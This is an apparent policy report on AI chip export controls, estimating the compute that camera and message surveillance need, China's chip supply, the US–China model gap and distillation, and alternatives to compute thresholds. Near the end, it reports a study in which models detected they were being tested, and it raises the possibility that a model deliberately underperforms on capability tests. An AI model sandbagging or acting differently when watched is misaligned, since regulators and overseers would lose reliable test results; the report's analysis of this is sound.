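|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces and vehicles | Camera or nearby box | Camera chip or small module | No |
| Searching saved embeddings | City data centre | Ordinary servers | No |
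| Questioning selected footage | Data centre | One H100 or ten V100s | H100 yes, V100 no |
| Reading selected posts and files | Police server or a commercial AI service | One H20, or several older chips | H20 yes, older chips mostly no |
| Examining all footage with a vision-language model | Large data centre | Hundreds or thousands of H100s | Yes, unless the buyer uses many more weak chips |

US sanctions on particular surveillance companies apply separately, whatever the speed of the chip.

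### A city's cameras under two designs

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a "City Brain" that tracks everything from emergency calls to waste disposal. Western media reported in 2021 that the system was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The study doesn't identify the chips the system uses, so the following estimate shows only what a network of that size would need.

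With analysis at the camera, each camera performs 1 trillion operations per second and sends only embeddings to a data centre. Suppose each camera sees one new face per second on average, and the data centre compares every face with 10 million known people:

290,000 faces × 10 million people × 1,024 operations ≈ 3 × 10^15 operations per second

About 80 V100s could do this at 30% of their peak speed, and software that skips unlikely matches would need far fewer. Every chip in this design is below the limits on arithmetic speed.

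For central analysis by a vision-language model, the estimate assumes that:

- each camera sends one frame every ten seconds, which becomes 1,000 tokens;
- the model has 8 billion parameters, so it performs 16 billion operations per token;
- the chips reach 40% of their peak 8-bit speed;
- the model answers in a few words, so nearly all the work is reading.

29,000 frames × 1,000 tokens × 16 billion operations ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 operations per second

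This is only 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the cameras do in the other design, although the model processes a hundredth as many images. Unlike the cameras' arithmetic, all of it has to happen in a data centre. The table shows how many chips that takes under different assumptions.

| What the model examines | H100s | H20s |
|---|---|---|
| One frame every ten seconds | 590 | 3,900 |
| The same, but only the 10% of frames that a camera chip flags | 59 | 390 |
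| One frame every ten seconds, with a 70-billion-parameter model | 5,100 | 34,000 |
| One frame every second | 5,900 | 39,000 |

The H20 does badly here because reading images is prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed. TPP is therefore a better guide to a chip's performance on this task than on most other uses of a finished model.

Few authorities would need to cover every camera. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared over 8,000 video channels with the police. Analysing one frame from each of those channels every ten seconds would take about 16 H100s.

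Money would not be much of an obstacle either. The frame rate and token count above come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calculated that a model costing $0.10 per million tokens could process all 100 million cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year. At that rate, Pudong's cameras would cost about $91 million a year. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, puts the price of Google's Gemini at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, which would bring the total to $254 million. Renting 590 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour would cost about $14 million, though the 8-billion-parameter model they would run is probably weaker than the models behind the other two figures.

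### What Chinese systems already do

Much of China's surveillance technology is older than the chip controls. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that American companies largely designed and built this technology over 25 years. The investigation used leaked emails, government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Until the US imposed sanctions, Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems. Procurement records show that both companies' chips remain critical to Chinese policing. Nvidia says it doesn't make surveillance systems or work with police in China.

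The worst abuses that Kang documents needed little AI by today's standards. In Xinjiang, where the authorities sent around a million people to camps and prisons, a policing platform combined records from many sources and tagged people with labels such as "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned them, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained. Ordinary database servers can match records and add up scores. The system was also crude. Engineers rushed to fix a software fault that had classed hundreds of people as high-risk, and a former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people. Officers were nevertheless told that "computers cannot lie". The Xinjiang government denies large-scale human rights violations and says it uses the technology against terrorism and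 crime.

Ryan and colleagues found that computer vision was already in widespread commercial use before the AI boom of the early 2020s, while generative AI in city brains is still at a fairly early stage. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had added DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. A county police bureau in Gansu said its own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers. These official announcements don't show how well the systems work.

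The ASPI study also describes how Chinese companies divide censorship between software and people. Baidu's commercial system uses automated classifiers to sort material by risk, and human reviewers handle satire, coded language and other difficult cases. Surveillance systems could save computing similarly by using small models to decide what a large one should examine. Models' weak language skills limit automation, as does a shortage of chips. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for effective monitoring, so the Chinese government is funding specialised models.

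### Reading posts, messages and files

AI developers have published some of the most detailed evidence about surveillance with language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese contractor, probably working for government clients, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings on dissidents and foreign media. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A Chinese office that monitors religious groups produced thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts.

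These volumes are small for a modern chip. The table gives estimates of the hardware needed to read them, and to do two much larger hypothetical tasks, using a 70-billion-parameter model on chips running at 40% of peak speed. The text lengths are assumptions, and the estimates leave out the time needed to write reports.

| Task | Tokens to read | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 155,216 tweets of 100 tokens | 16 million | One H20 for 5 hours |
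| 5,000 investigations a month, with 100,000 tokens of material each | 500 million a month | One H20 for a week each month |
| All messages from 25 million phones, at ten a day of 50 tokens | 12.5 billion a day | 170 H20s |
| All messages from a billion people, at 50 a day of 50 tokens | 2.5 trillion a day | 34,000 H20s or 5,100 H100s |

Even the last task would take about as many chips as running the same model on Pudong's cameras. A single camera sampled once every ten seconds produces as many tokens a day as the messages of about 3,500 people.

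Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. When an official enters a phone number, a language model writes a file on it, and the platform doesn't require a court order. The platform runs on local hardware with local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Anthropic doesn't identify the hardware. If officials requested 1,000 files a day and each drew on 50,000 tokens of records, one H20 could process those records.

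OpenAI has found similar activity. Its *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and correct code for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one user who wanted help planning a tool to scan social media for political and religious content, and another who wanted a proposal for a system that would warn police about the travel of "high-risk" Uyghurs. Neither used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had put the systems into use. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with running the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 (an image-recognition model) locally. OpenAI couldn't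 confirm this claim.

Developers can see only what people do on their services, so an agency that relies entirely on local models would not appear in these reports. But the cases show that a surveillance unit may not need its own chips, since Chinese and Iranian operators reached Claude over the internet despite Anthropic's restrictions.

### How much of China's computing goes to surveillance?

No public source measures how much computing AI surveillance needs. The nearest estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the computing that different uses of AI would need. It estimates that all inference in China requires about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Of these, it assigns 45,000 to a miscellaneous category that combines government surveillance, military-related uses and industrial systems, without a separate figure for surveillance.

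The author is "least confident" in the 45,000 figure, for two reasons. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and tracking a person from one camera to another may take data-centre chips even when the cameras themselves detect people. Almost no public information exists about military use. The author also asks whether surveillance needs computing comparable to an H100's or mostly simpler processing.

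The Pudong estimate gives a way to test the figure of 45,000 H100s. Extending central analysis to 650 million cameras, at one frame every ten seconds, would take about 1.3 million H100s, nearly half of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Even if all 45,000 were used for video, they would cover only about 22 million cameras, or 3% to 4% of the total. The figure is therefore plausible if most cameras do their own recognition and large models examine only selected footage. It would be far too low if China were using vision-language models on all its cameras, but the ASPI study's account of city brains suggests that it isn't.

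### What chip controls can restrict

Controls based on chip performance came too late to prevent mass face recognition, and their thresholds are too high to affect it. Restrictions on particular buyers seem to have had more effect. Kang reports that the flow of American technology to Chinese surveillance slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang, though Chinese companies have since built on that technology and replaced some of it. Performance limits might make it more expensive to read a whole country's messages, but would hardly affect monitoring of chosen targets. A country's stock of advanced chips is therefore a poor indicator of how closely it can watch its dissidents.

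Analysing all video with large models is the main exception, because it depends so heavily on the number of chips. An authority short of chips would have to analyse fewer frames, use a smaller model or select footage with recognition software that needs less computing. Each option would miss some events, but perhaps not many that the police care about.

A surveillance program may run short of staff before it runs short of chips. If one face in a million wrongly triggered an alarm, officers in Pudong would have to check about 25,000 false alarms a day under the assumptions above. Collecting data can also take many people, and Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers to do it door to door. Better models could screen alarms so that officers have fewer to check, but this would take more chips.

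Any restriction on video analysis would weaken as models improved. If the work a fixed set of chips can do keeps growing about threefold a year, and video models improve as fast as language models, the number of H100s needed to watch every camera in China would fall from 1.3 million to about 48,000 in three years. That is close to the number ChinaTalk already assigns to surveillance, military and industrial uses combined.

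## Do countries with fewer advanced chips have weaker AI?

Countries with fewer advanced chips seem to have weaker AI, but the gap between the United States and China is smaller than one would expect from their difference in chips. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet on most measures the best Chinese models are only three to ten months behind. Capability rises slowly with compute, and Chinese developers also learn from American models and use smuggled or rented American chips. The chip shortage probably limits how many people and AI agents China can serve more than how good its best model is.

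### How much computing power does China have?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates, by different authors, of China's AI computing power. One counted the chips that China could have obtained by every route, and the other worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the authors compared results only after they had finished. The table shows the first estimate, with the last row calculated by subtraction.

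| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s, bought legally | 217,000 |
| Nvidia H20s, bought legally | 224,000 |
| AMD chips, bought legally | 22,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 |
| Everything else, mainly Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad | About 1.9 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Rented and smuggled chips are much harder to count, and the 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The researchers are confident only that the figure is right within a factor of ten. The close match between the two methods is encouraging, but each is so uncertain that the match could be luck.

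The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 200,000 higher than ChinaTalk's figures for 2024 and 2025 combined. In customs records for those two years, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

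The total also measures only arithmetic speed, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth, they would count as about 1.8 million H100s. The total therefore probably understates China's capacity to run models relative to its capacity to train them.

Epoch AI's import records show that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk estimates China's share at 14% of the world's total, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

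### How much can China make for itself?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will make 1.5 million of them this year, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its newest chip does arithmetic about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. From these two differences, they calculate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power. The gap may be smaller for running models, since DeepSeek's results imply that one Nvidia Blackwell chip does the work of a little over three Huawei Ascend chips. Because Nvidia will make four times as many chips, its advantage would then be about 13-fold.

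Even this output depends on foreign parts, including high-bandwidth memory, which US rules have barred foreign suppliers from selling to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. Huawei also stockpiled processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, equivalent to about a million H100s according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

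China's current computing power may therefore overstate what it could sustain if the controls worked as intended. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, down from just under 4% in 2026. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, that figure would rise to about 11%.

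Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, mostly or entirely from two older models of Huawei's Ascend chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

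If the whole Horinger site trained one model at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it could reach 10^26 FLOP, the training threshold in California and New York, in about five weeks. Colossus 2 would take two and a half days. A run ten times larger would take Horinger almost a year and Colossus 2 less than a month. Domestic chips are therefore enough to train a model above every current legal threshold, but Huawei could attempt far fewer runs of that size and would wait much longer to learn whether each had worked.

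### How far behind are Chinese models?

| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| LM Arena (user votes) | February 2025 | 5 points |
| LM Arena | March 2026 | 39 points |
| Public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Length of task that models complete half the time | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
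| Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress | December 2026 | 3 months |

The average comes from Epoch AI, and the LM Arena scores come from Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports the split between public and private tests, and a US government study in May that found a gap similar to the one on the private tests. The September figure is Mozilla's, from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Both this figure and the last row compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the best open-weight models were Chinese. The December figure is Raschka's, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

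The LM Arena scores have led to some misleading headlines. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7%. That figure is a 39-point lead divided by a score of nearly 1,500, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The gap on this measure was smaller a year earlier, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind and users were almost evenly divided.

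Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's average gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

A seven-month lag means that an American model reached China's present level seven months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time China will need to reach the present American level. The two periods are equal only if both countries keep progressing at the same pace. China could need considerably longer than seven months if its chip stockpiles run out or it loses access to rented chips.

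### What lead should 16 times the compute give?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to connect these two gaps. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from an estimate that top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. It concludes from how capability has historically risen with compute that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer trains on another company's model without permission, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch AI observes.

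Each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant amount of capability, so the conversion can be written as:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × number of doublings

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months at 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings, so the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Growth rates offer a rough check on the 13-month figure. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of two to six a year, the combined effect equals a 10- to 30-fold annual increase in training compute. At that rate, a 16-fold advance takes 10 to 14 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a longer lag, with a tenfold advantage giving a lead of one to two years,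 so a 16-fold advantage would give 14 to 29 months. Thirteen months is therefore plausible, but towards the low end of the published conversions.

This estimate depends heavily on which compute one compares. Epoch AI's national shares give a ratio of seven instead of 16. With that ratio, the same formula predicts a lead of nine months, so distillation would have to account for only about two months, not 6.5. The ratio also differs between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

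Also, only part of total compute is used for training. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and they have far more customers than Chinese companies do. If Chinese developers use a larger share of their compute for training, the difference in training compute between the models is smaller than 16-fold, and we should expect a smaller American lead.

### How much does distillation explain?

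Distillation has become more useful as developers have moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A model learning by trial and error may need many attempts to solve a hard problem, while a model that copies a stronger one can start from a worked solution. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

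IFP based its estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its own R1 model. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by a much larger one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works, but it is weak evidence of how many months distillation saves at the frontier. The small model had more room to improve than a Chinese model that is already close to Claude. DeepSeek could also train it on the larger model's complete reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning.

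Hiding the reasoning protects some abilities better than others. When Claude works on software, the developer's computer receives its edits and commands, and tests show whether the result works. A competitor can train on those actions without seeing any reasoning. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, and its campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks. (Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter rules against them.)

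Several writers think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on text from frontier models is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating groups of agents. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

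ChinaTalk argues instead that 6.5 months understates how much China gains overall by following American companies. Chinese developers can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning a few months after American companies do, at a much lower price. They also read about techniques that others have shown to work, and may steal secrets. On this view, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had to work alone.

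These views conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can make real innovations and still save months by copying. But the arithmetic doesn't determine how much each contributes. IFP's estimate leaves a gap that matches the observed one, but so would a smaller distillation effect combined with good engineering, cheaper data or a different compute ratio.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the American lead should grow by several months as the effect of earlier copying fades. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lead could reach nine months. But the US also restricted rented chips in November, so either change could explain a wider lead.

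### Have the controls failed?

The claim that export controls on advanced chips had failed became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model rivalled the best American ones, and DeepSeek put its training cost at about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who said the controls had failed. The $6 million covered only a final training run, so it wasn't good evidence that chips had stopped mattering.

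A better argument is that the American lead has averaged only seven months since 2023, although controls began in October 2022. If a shortage of chips weakened Chinese AI substantially, we might expect the lead to have grown steadily. But sales of the H800 and then the H20 left large gaps in the controls for most of the period up to April 2025. IFP's formula also predicts a constant lead if the compute ratio stays constant.

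The formula suggests that even a large change in China's chip supply would change the gap only modestly. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which the US exported three million H200 chips in a year, more computing power than China could make for itself until at least 2028. That would roughly double China's total, which by IFP's conversion would narrow the gap by a little over three months. Whether three months justifies the controls is a political judgement, but the estimate suggests that they would not keep China years behind.

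RAND argues that the controls affect a whole AI industry more than a single training run. It compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product by prioritizing it, but it can't make as many units or try as many designs. A country can therefore have a good flagship model while the rest of its AI industry is seriously short of chips.

Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from what Chinese companies do:

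- Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.
- Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year for AI work, although Nvidia makes those cards for gaming and design.
- In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

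Such effort suggests that the chips are hard to do without. The second and third examples come from 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported unused capacity in Asian data centres after the US tightened its rules on rented chips. This suggests that the rules kept out Chinese customers who had been using those chips.

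Chinese developers' statements support this, but not consistently. In January 2026, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). In June, after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. A former ByteDance researcher said in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that shortages of chips and good data had led some developers to distil Claude. If so, the chip controls helped cause some of the distillation that makes them look less effective.

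ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report, he thinks that copying can keep narrowing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader. Distillation is a limited substitute for chips because a developer can't copy a capability that no other model has yet.

### What else could explain the gap?

Smuggled and rented chips weaken the link between export controls and the compute that Chinese companies can use. But the 2.8 million total already includes these chips, so they don't explain why China does so well with the compute it has. Distillation does explain it, along with anything else that raises capability without adding chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the capability that China derives from the United States,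 which it would lose if the US cut off access, from the capability it produces with its own chips, talent and data.

Talent is spread more evenly than chips. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, but many of them work for American companies. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. She adds that Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and can offer less compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips also makes it harder for them to recruit.

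Better algorithms are another possible explanation, but American developers can also adopt the important efficiency improvements that DeepSeek and others have published. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect a company with less compute to find such improvements faster, since it can run fewer experiments. Electricity doesn't explain much either. China generates about twice as much as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips, but Qian points out that China can't turn that power into computing without more chips and memory.

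The effect of money is harder to separate from the effect of chips. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies would therefore probably own fewer chips even without export controls. But they might earn and invest more if they could buy better chips. Two countries are too small a sample to separate these effects statistically.

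### Does cheaper inference make chips more important?

If models keep getting cheaper to run, a country might need fewer chips. CFR expects the reverse for China, because demand for computing is growing so fast that its shortage will get worse. The argument turns on a simple product:

chips needed = amount of work × computing per unit of work

Suppose better models and software cut the computing needed per unit of work by two-thirds each year. If demand grows tenfold in a year, meeting it takes 3.3 times as many chips. If demand only doubles, it takes a third fewer. Cheaper inference therefore makes chips scarcer only if use grows faster than efficiency.

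So far it has. By one count, token use grew 25-fold in the past year, though part of that growth came from longer answers.

China may still have room to run more inference. ChinaTalk estimates that all inference in the country needs 237,000 H100-equivalents, only 8% of China's total. Companies would need more than that in practice, because demand peaks during the day and some chips sit idle. If the requirement grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 2.6 million in two years, almost as much as China's entire stock in April. Most of that stock is used for training and experiments, so a shortage would come sooner unless supply kept up.

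Prices give mixed evidence about whether there are already too few chips for inference. CFR reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. But GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 is exceptionally large, which may explain the difference better than a chip shortage does. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, which a large Chinese company can afford but most organisations can't.

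The United States keeps its advantage in scale as models become more efficient. If both countries can use the same improvement, a country with 16 times the chips can still run 16 times as many agents. The value of the extra agents depends on what they do. Agents doing customer service or routine programming may produce nearly 16 times as much value, as long as there are enough customers. A military headquarters that needs 200 agents might gain almost nothing from another 3,000.

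Searching for something hard to find falls in between. Suppose one country can make 100 attempts to find a serious flaw in a piece of software, and the other can make 1,600. Their chances of finding it depend on how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

| Chance per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
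| 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

The extra chips make a large difference to the hard search but none to the easy one. As models improve, a search can move from the bottom row to the top, where the country with fewer chips also succeeds. The argument that cheaper inference makes chips more valuable therefore assumes that people will keep finding harder work for the agents. AI research is the most important candidate for such work. If agents can carry out a large share of the experiments needed to develop the next model, the country that can run more of them may also develop new capabilities sooner, and its lead in months could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

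## What could rules on AI developers measure instead?

No single measure can replace training compute. Capability tests are the best guide to what a model can do, but they are slow, and testing with too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. A developer's research spending is known before training starts, but it doesn't show which of its models are dangerous. The most workable rules use an easily obtained measure to decide which developers and models to examine, then use capability tests to decide what happens next.

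Anthropic has given regulators a new reason to look for alternatives to compute thresholds. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, these include models that advanced the frontier. California's law doesn't treat a model below 10^26 as a frontier model, however capable it is. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, as some experts advised, would probably have exempted most of these models too, though the EU counts compute more broadly, which might put some of them above the threshold.

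Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so this threshold could go out of date in the same way.

Five questions help to compare the alternatives:

- Does the measure track capability?
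- Is it known before release?
- Can outsiders check it?
- Is it hard to game?
- Does it keep its meaning as the technology changes?

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold starts from an ability that worries the regulator, such as finding flaws in software. Testers build tasks that require it, choose the score at which legal duties begin, and try to get the best possible performance out of the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the result with a suitable base case. For example, if novices complete 10% of a dangerous procedure with a search engine, the model adds little if they complete 12% with its help, and a lot if they complete 40%.

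Raman and colleagues acknowledge that capability is still an imperfect proxy for risk. Some researchers would prefer a threshold on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. But estimates for rare catastrophes can be so uncertain that they give a broad range instead of a clear threshold. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, with duties starting well before a model reaches the level that regulators fear.

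A margin is also useful because tests often understate what a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts looks weak if testers try once, but someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a success has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Tools and fine-tuning can raise that chance further. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to test thoroughly, so the rules would have to require a minimum testing effort or give outside testers enough access to test the model themselves.

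Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. It describes a study of whether six models respected warnings, both in a test and in comparable real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures:

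| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested | 57% to 84% | 5% to 24% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10 to 37 points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models did not behave better in the test than in real use, possibly because many misidentified its purpose. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. Test results matched real cases only approximately, but OpenAI notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

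This study measured behaviour rather than ability. The corresponding danger for a capability threshold is that a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, and a regulator couldn't easily distinguish it from a model that lacks the ability.

The timing of tests also matters. Testers need a trained model but can finish before its release, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for months. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under a rule that requires tests only before release, Anthropic would not yet have had to test the stronger model.

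### Combining many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly. On the MMLU knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A legal threshold of 85% would have identified the most advanced models in 2023 but would be of little use now.

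An index that combines many benchmarks can last longer than a single benchmark, because testers can add harder ones as models improve. Ho and colleagues developed a method that puts benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index also registers improvements that add little to training compute. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year.

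A threshold on the index would still leave some models' status uncertain. Suppose the threshold were 145. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, so it would clearly be above. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, but its interval runs from 142.6 to 147.3, so it could be on either side. At 14 points a year, that interval covers four months of progress. A regulator could treat any model whose interval includes the threshold as above it, but would then have to examine a few more models.

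Companies would also have to use the same index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the research group, Anthropic's internal version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Private questions make it harder for developers to train for the test, but someone outside the companies would have to hold them.

The main weakness of an index as a legal trigger is that it is an average. A specialised biology model could be dangerous and still have a low index score because it does badly on everything else. A high score is a good reason to run specific tests, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe.

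### Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Effective compute keeps the operation count but corrects it for progress in algorithms:

effective compute = raw training compute × efficiency factor

The factor is how many times more compute a reference year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer trains a model in 2026 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the California threshold, and the reference year is 2023, the result depends on how quickly efficiency improved between those years.

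| Efficiency gain per year | Factor after three years | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Sixfold | 216 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Ninefold | 729 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

All three results are far above 10^26, so a threshold on effective compute would cover this model even though a threshold on raw compute would not. But the largest result is 27 times the smallest, and all three are compatible with Ho and colleagues' estimates.

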